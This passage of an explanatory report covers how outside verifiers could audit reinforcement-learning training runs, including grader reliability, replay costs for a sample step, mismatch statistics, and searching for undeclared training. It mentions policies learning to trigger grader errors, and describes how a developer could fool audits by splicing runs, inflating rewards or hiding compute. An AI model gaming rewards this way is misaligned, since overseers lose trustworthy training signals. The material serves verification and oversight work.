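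Hu and colleagues describe the loss of throughput from scoring without batching as severe. The loss is probably smaller for long texts, since a long rollout can keep a chip busy by itself. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* reports that grouping texts of similar length raised GPU throughput by roughly 35% over scoring them one at a time, so giving up batching would have reduced the speed by about a quarter. A developer could instead score rollouts at full speed and record the batch sizes, as Cankaya does for generated text.

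### Judging models

A judging model generates a verdict, often after some reasoning, so its rewards vary for the same reasons rollouts do. Prime Intellect's collection includes about 137,600 search tasks, many of which need a judging model because a correct answer can take different forms.

With sampling turned off, model judges usually give the same verdict when rerun. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same answers five times and found at least 95.54% agreement between runs for every model and prompt. But if each verdict independently has a 95% chance of recurring, all 16 rewards in a group will match only about 44% of the time.

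Sampling makes this much worse. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) asked three models to choose the better of two conversations, three times each with the same settings. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. But on a separate task, judging whether summaries were accurate, the majority of three sampled verdicts matched human labels slightly better than a single unsampled verdict did. A developer may therefore have good reason to use a grader that is harder to replay.

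If the developer runs its own judge, it can make even sampled verdicts repeatable the same way as rollouts, for example by using vLLM's batch-invariant mode and recording seeds. If exact regeneration fails, the verifier can check the judge's reply with Token-DiFR, as long as the developer kept the whole reply and not just the score.

### Judges run by other companies

None of this works for a model that the developer accesses through another company's API, because the developer doesn't have the weights and may not be able to set a seed. The company can also change the model without changing its name.

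Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score student essays through a platform that offered no seed. The average score shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through the study. An auditor checking a run a year later might find that most of its judges were no longer available.

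A uniform shift would do less harm under GRPO than you might expect from these numbers. If a new version scores every rollout in a group 100 points lower, the group's average also falls by 100 and the advantages stay the same. A change causes problems when it comes partway through a group, affects some kinds of answer more than others, or pushes scores across a pass mark.

Developers can watch for changes in the judge by sending it a fixed set of test items at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. If the developer seals these results with the training records, the verifier can at least see when the judge changed. The rewards still depend on the judge's recorded replies, so the verifier needs a signature or network capture to authenticate them, as for any other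 live service.

### Human ratings and user feedback

A verifier can't recompute a human rating the way it can rerun a program. It could ask the same rater again, but the rater may remember the first answer or have changed their mind. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing collections of human ratings don't record how often raters agree with themselves, so there is little basis for estimating how many mismatches to expect. Agreement between different raters is often modest. In one collection of summary ratings that they discuss, agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 among crowd workers. Among experts, it was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second.

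A new panel of raters can test whether a large set of ratings is plausible on average, but not whether a particular rating is genuine. For that, the verifier needs evidence from outside the developer, such as ratings signed by the company that employed the raters. User feedback is even harder to verify, because a thumbs-up in a chat application reflects one person's reaction at one moment, and the developer usually controls the only record of it.

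Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the rollouts. The verifier can replay that training as a supervised run and rerun the reward model to recompute the scores. It still has to trust the ratings, but these are a fixed set that the developer can commit to before reinforcement learning begins.

### Whether the grader rewards the right thing

A successful rerun shows that the declared grader gives these rewards to these rollouts, but not that the grader rewards what the developer says it does. Even a perfect replay would reproduce the grader's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports such errors by two graders on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based grader rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judging model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong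 ones.

Repeatability can be a misleading sign of quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges that were highly consistent across reruns but strongly influenced by which of two answers came first. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small judge that repeated its scores 97.3% of the time agreed less well with people than another small judge that repeated its scores 92.3% of the time.

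Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a grader accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, purely at random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

before any division by the standard deviation. Accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones would leave 70% of the signal. In one experiment they review, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors, although a different model collapsed at 30%. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger, like the one for "python", are far more dangerous.

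To find such errors, a verifier must test the grader itself. It can read a rule's code or a judge's rubric, and submit answers known to be right or wrong. Xin's method tests graders with rewritten versions of correct answers, without needing people or another model to settle disputes. For example, it revealed that one grader accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because the grader allowed an error of 0.01%.

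A reward model is harder to inspect, because a verifier can't tell from its weights which phrases raise the score. The recorded rollouts can help narrow the search. In the experiments with triggers, the damage depended partly on how often the policy already produced the trigger, since training can't reinforce text that never appears. A verifier can therefore look for unusual features that high-scoring rollouts share, rescore the rollouts without them, and check whether the scores fall. This could still miss a preference spread across many ordinary features, such as a slight bias toward one company's products.

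## Carrying out an audit: one training step worked through

A verifier rarely has the computing power to run every check on every training step. Before the run starts, the verifier and the developer have to agree on what the developer will record, what the verifier will recompute, and how much disagreement they will accept. In ReplayAudit's design, the sealed record includes the rule for selecting steps and the number of checks, so neither side can quietly change the audit afterwards.

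### Recording rollouts or regenerating them

The biggest choice is whether to store the rollouts in full. The developer can keep every rollout and let the verifier score the recorded text. Or it can keep only the prompts, seeds, policy weights and a hash of each rollout, and the verifier can regenerate the text and check whether its hash matches. The table compares these options and a mixture of the two for the example run. A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

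| | Record and score | Regenerate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, besides weights and tool replies | 330 GB | 0.13 GB of hashes | 330 GB |
| Verifier's computation per step | About 4 chip-hours | About 20 chip-hours | About 4.3 chip-hours |
| Burden on the developer | Detailed logging | Batch-invariant generation, or a log of every batch size | Both |
| What a pass proves | The declared policy would very probably have picked these tokens with these seeds | The declared policy and seeds produce exactly this text | The weaker result for every rollout, the stronger one for a sample |
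| Where it fails | Changes too small for the test to notice, and policy versions a step or two apart | One unrecorded difference in software, batching or timing can spoil the comparison | Small changes outside the regenerated sample |

Saving storage is a weak reason to choose regeneration. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a dense 70-billion-parameter model. The developer must also give the verifier controlled access to the weights under either method, since both need them.

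The strongest argument for recording rollout text is that the verifier needs the whole batch to replay an update. Without the recorded text, it would first have to regenerate all 4,096 rollouts, and one wrong token would change the gradient. The mixed procedure avoids this by having the developer record everything, so the verifier can score many rollouts and regenerate a few.

### Matching the checks to the claim

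An audit should start from a specific claim, such as that training follows agreed code and data. This example comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on verification equipment. In reinforcement learning, the claim covers several narrower ones that need different checks.

To test whether the developer used the declared reward, the verifier regrades a sample of rollouts, recomputes the advantages and replays the update. It needs both the regrading and the replay, because replaying the update alone would miss false rewards in the record, and regrading alone would miss a developer that recorded the correct rewards but trained on different ones.

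A claim about the order of events needs evidence of timing. A sealed hash shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the developer could have produced its contents weeks earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest making results depend on a value the verifier supplies, so that the developer can't produce them before receiving it. For example, each rollout's seed could include a random number that a public beacon released just before generation began. If the rollout follows that seed, the developer must have generated it after the number was released and before the record was sealed.

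Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could join pieces of different runs into one record. Only the step at the join would fail a replay, so checking ten of 1,000 steps would have a 1% chance of finding it. They recommend testing every segment with checks that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes. The weight patches described earlier would help, because a switch to a different model would probably change far more than the usual 1% of the 16-bit weights.

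The claim that the developer used no undeclared data is harder to establish. Within the sampled steps, the verifier can confirm that the prompts are on the committed list and that the tool replies are genuine. It can also rule out extra training after the last recorded step by checking that the model in use matches the final sealed hash.

The finished model can provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's logs. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with a reference checkpoint to test whether particular prompts were used in training. However, prompts that the base model already handled well leave little trace, and the verifier has to know which prompts to test.

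Many rules for frontier AI cover models based on their total training compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcement still relies on what developers report. A verifier can calculate the compute for the declared work from the number of tokens and the size of the model, and replay a sample of that work to check it. The total should include discarded rollouts, which used compute even though they never reached the trainer. Replay can't show whether the developer declared all its work.

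### Checking step 612

Suppose the random draw picks step 612 of the example run, and the tasks are coding problems with test suites as graders. The verifier then does the following:

1. It checks the hashes of the starting state, the batch and the final state.
2. It confirms that the 256 prompts are on the committed list and that the record accounts for every attempt, including discarded ones.
3. It scores all 4,096 rollouts against their seeds.
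4. It picks four prompts at random and regenerates all 16 attempts at each, or 64 rollouts.
5. It picks 200 other prompts, takes one rollout from each, reruns the sandbox commands and runs the graders' tests again.
6. It recomputes all the advantages, replays the update and compares the new training state with the sealed one.

Cankaya proposes giving only the inputs to the fast machine that does the recomputation, and having a separate, simpler device compare its result with the developer's claim. This prevents a compromised machine from copying the expected answer.

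Scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the update takes about six. These figures ignore attention, which would add roughly a tenth. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, scoring the whole batch takes

$$\frac{2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.1 \times 10^{7})}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 14{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 4 \text{ chip-hours}$$

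The update takes three times as long. The remaining costs depend on the assumptions in this table:

| Check | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score 4,096 rollouts | Two operations per parameter per token | 4 chip-hours |
| Replay the update | Six operations per parameter per token | 12 chip-hours |
| Regenerate 64 rollouts | Five times the cost of scoring, per token | 0.3 chip-hours |
| Rerun 200 sandboxes | Three minutes each | 10 container-hours |
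| Regrade 200 rollouts | 21 seconds each, the average in Ding and colleagues' tests | 1.2 container-hours |

The total is about 16 chip-hours, plus 11 hours on an ordinary processor running one container at a time. A supervised step with the same number of tokens would need only the 12 chip-hours for the update. If a reward model as large as the policy had graded the rollouts, rescoring the whole batch would add 4 chip-hours.

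Under the same assumptions, the developer spent 20 chip-hours generating the rollouts and 12 on the update. The audit still takes only about half that total, because scoring text takes less compute than generating it. Replaying a supervised step, by contrast, repeats all of the original work.

These estimates assume an optimistic speed of about 40% of an H100's peak, while Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining. At 20%, every chip-hour figure would double. The verifier also needs at least 13 H100s just to hold the full training state, which takes up 980 GB, because each chip has 80 GB of memory. An exact replay may need many more if it has to divide the work the same way as the original run.

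### Reaching the starting state

The estimate of 16 chip-hours assumes that the developer kept the full training state from just before step 612. If it saved a state only every 50 steps, the verifier would have to start from step 600 and replay 11 other updates first, which would take another 132 chip-hours. For a randomly chosen step, this extra replay would take 294 chip-hours on average, about 18 times as much compute as the other checks combined.

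This problem already appears in small audits. In Xia and colleagues' test on a 100-step supervised run, training took 363 seconds and the audit took about 145, even though the audit stopped early. The verifier spent much of that time rebuilding earlier states. In separate measurements on a model of the same size, replaying a step took about 3.6 seconds, while loading a checkpoint took only 0.1 seconds.

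A verifier could avoid the extra replays by making its random choice right after the developer seals each step. The developer would hold the latest training states in temporary storage, keep them if the verifier selected the step, and otherwise delete them. At a selection rate of 1%, the developer would keep the states before and after about ten steps. This would take about 20 TB, the same as saving one state every 50 steps. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach to storing user data, in which the verifier chooses from a list of hashes. The verifier must accept only one record for each step, so that the developer can't try again with another.

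Auditing ten steps this way would take about 160 chip-hours, or 0.5% of the roughly 32,000 that the run used. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, the audit would have a 65% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only ten were false, the chance would be about 10%.

The verifier can check rollouts more thinly across the whole run. Cankaya notes that if a share $p$ of records is false and each check reliably exposes a false record, $n$ random checks find at least one with probability

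$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Checking 3,000 rollouts gives a 95% chance of finding a false one if 0.1% are false, whether the run contains 100,000 rollouts or 4.1 million, because the formula doesn't depend on the run's size. Scoring 3,000 rollouts from the example run would take only about 3 chip-hours, though the verifier would need the weights for nearly every step. Sampling can't replace the full audit of a few steps, because a small sample spread across the run doesn't include the complete batch needed to check an update.

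### Audits that exist so far

No published audit appears to cover a complete multi-turn agent run, though existing work covers parts of one. Xia and colleagues carried out the full sequence of sealing, random selection and replay, but for supervised fine-tuning. *INTELLECT-2* checked rollouts from untrusted workers while its organizers controlled the trainer.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* describes an audit that replays every environment transition, but notes that passing doesn't certify the optimizer state, the random-number state or the training software's settings. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with a limited budget, includes a replay checklist for its own GRPO run. The checklist marks the source code, settings, available actions and grader results as "recorded", which is weaker than an outside party repeating the work.

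More practical evidence may come from pilot systems. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including negative ones.

### How many mismatches to accept

Some checks should never produce a mismatch if the training record is honest. Files should match their hashes, and batch-invariant generation with the right software should reproduce every token. But sandboxes and graders sometimes give different results on honest reruns, so the verifier has to know how often this happens before it can judge a mismatch.

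To measure the rate, the verifier can run some of the declared tasks itself, grade the results, and grade them again later with the equipment it will use in the audit. It shouldn't rely on the developer's estimate, because a developer that overstated the honest rate could alter some rewards undetected.

Suppose 2% of rewards change in honest reruns. In a sample of 200 rollouts, the expected number of mismatches and the standard deviation are

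$$200 \times 0.02 = 4 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{200 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 2$$

Twelve mismatches in the audit of step 612 would be four standard deviations above the expected number. Fewer than one honest audit in 1,000 would produce that many, so the result would call for an inquiry. Eight mismatches would be much weaker evidence, since about one honest audit in 20 would produce at least that many. A verifier that audits ten steps could easily see such a result once by chance.

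The accuracy of this calculation depends on the accuracy of the measured rate. If the 2% came from 500 reruns, its standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be 3.2%. At that rate, about 3% of honest audits would find 12 or more mismatches. Measuring the rate on 5,000 reruns would reduce the standard error to 0.2 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that mismatches are independent. One unstable test could change the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same prompt, so the audit takes each of its 200 rollouts from a different prompt.

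A sample of 200 can still miss a fair amount of cheating. If the developer altered enough rewards to raise the mismatch rate from 2% to 5%, the sample would contain ten mismatches on average, and only about 30% of audits would reach the limit of 12. With 1,000 rollouts spread over several steps, an honest record would give about 20 mismatches and the altered one about 50. A limit of 38, again four standard deviations above the honest average, would catch the altered record more than 95% of the time. Running the tests on the larger sample would take about six container-hours, at 21 seconds per rollout.

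The verifier should also look at what the mismatches have in common. If the recorded reward is higher than the new one in all 12 cases, the developer may have inflated the scores. But a package missing from the verifier's machine would produce the same pattern, because it turns passes into failures.

### What happens after a failed check

Cankaya calls the task of finding the cause of a mismatch the "attribution problem". A mismatch could result from cheating, a hardware fault, or audit software that mishandles an unusual case. The audit deters cheating much less if the developer can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

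Cankaya's proposed system separates three ways in which a check can fail:

- **The developer can't supply the data, or the data don't match the sealed hash.** The developer fails the check outright.
- **The recomputed result differs from the recorded one.** The developer may have given false information about the computation or run something else, or there may be a technical fault. The two sides have to investigate.
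- **The computers in the audit room disagree with one another.** The system releases no result, and the disagreement itself becomes the subject of an investigation.

The two sides also have to agree on how often faults may occur. The developer worries about faults too, because the verifier's equipment could send out secrets through deliberate faults, each of which can reveal one bit. Cankaya therefore recommends setting a fixed allowance for faults and becoming suspicious only when the number exceeds it. He also wants the two sides to test beforehand for common false alarms and to agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice.

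He doesn't specify what the investigation should involve because that is partly a political question. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly serious responses. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It can then take more samples in the suspicious area. If the matter remains unclear, it can ask for more intrusive access, including letting people inspect material that only software would normally check. In extreme cases, it can demand that the developer shut down some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. The parties enforcing an agreement can also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a developer can't commit a large violation through many small, doubtful ones.

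The verifier would start by asking the developer to explain the 12 mismatches in step 612. A good explanation is one the verifier can test. If the developer blames a missing package, for example, installing it should make the mismatches disappear, and rollouts that didn't use the package should be unaffected. If the explanation fails, the verifier can regrade the other 3,896 rollouts in about 23 container-hours to see whether the mismatch rate stays high.

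Random hardware errors would be unlikely to explain 12 mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2015 that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the entire example run would have about a 0.1% chance of even one such error. AI chips may be less reliable than the devices in those studies, but an isolated error should still disappear when the verifier repeats the work.

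### Work missing from the declaration

Even a perfect audit of the declared run can't show that the developer ran nothing else. The developer could copy the checkpoint from step 600 to another cluster, continue training it on forbidden tasks, and use the resulting model in secret. Every step of the declared run would still replay correctly. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared work as a separate problem, in which the verifier has to account for the use of known data centers and look for hidden ones.

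For known data centers, one method compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. For the example run, the formula gives about 32,000 chip-hours at 20% utilization and about 128,000 at 5%. If the verifier accepted a figure of 5% when the true figure was 20%, the developer would have about 96,000 chip-hours that the run did not use, enough for three more runs of the same size.

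Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization, so that the developer has to justify any additional time. This is difficult for reinforcement learning because an honest developer's chips may spend long periods waiting for tools or for a few slow rollouts. Cankaya suggests that detailed replay could help, since the batch sizes and software settings it confirms also indicate how busy the chips were. Measurements of power use and network traffic could provide further evidence.

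Undeclared work is a greater concern in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because most of the computation can be generation, which a developer could pass off as serving customers. One of Amodo's example claims is that a cluster performs inference and no training. That could be true of a cluster that only generated rollouts for a training run elsewhere.

The machines that generate rollouts also need little communication with one another, as INTELLECT-2 showed by using volunteers' machines in scattered locations. A rule that covers only large, tightly connected clusters could therefore miss much of the work.

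However, the limited communication makes declared generation easier to monitor. Cankaya estimates that network taps could surround groups of a few hundred inference chips, which are much smaller than the groups training might need. Within a monitored group, the taps would record undeclared rollouts as well as declared ones, and the developer would have to explain both.

Taps can't reveal a site that the verifier doesn't know about. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. It is still unclear how much hidden computation an agreement could tolerate, and Cankaya's open questions include how much covert reinforcement learning would matter.
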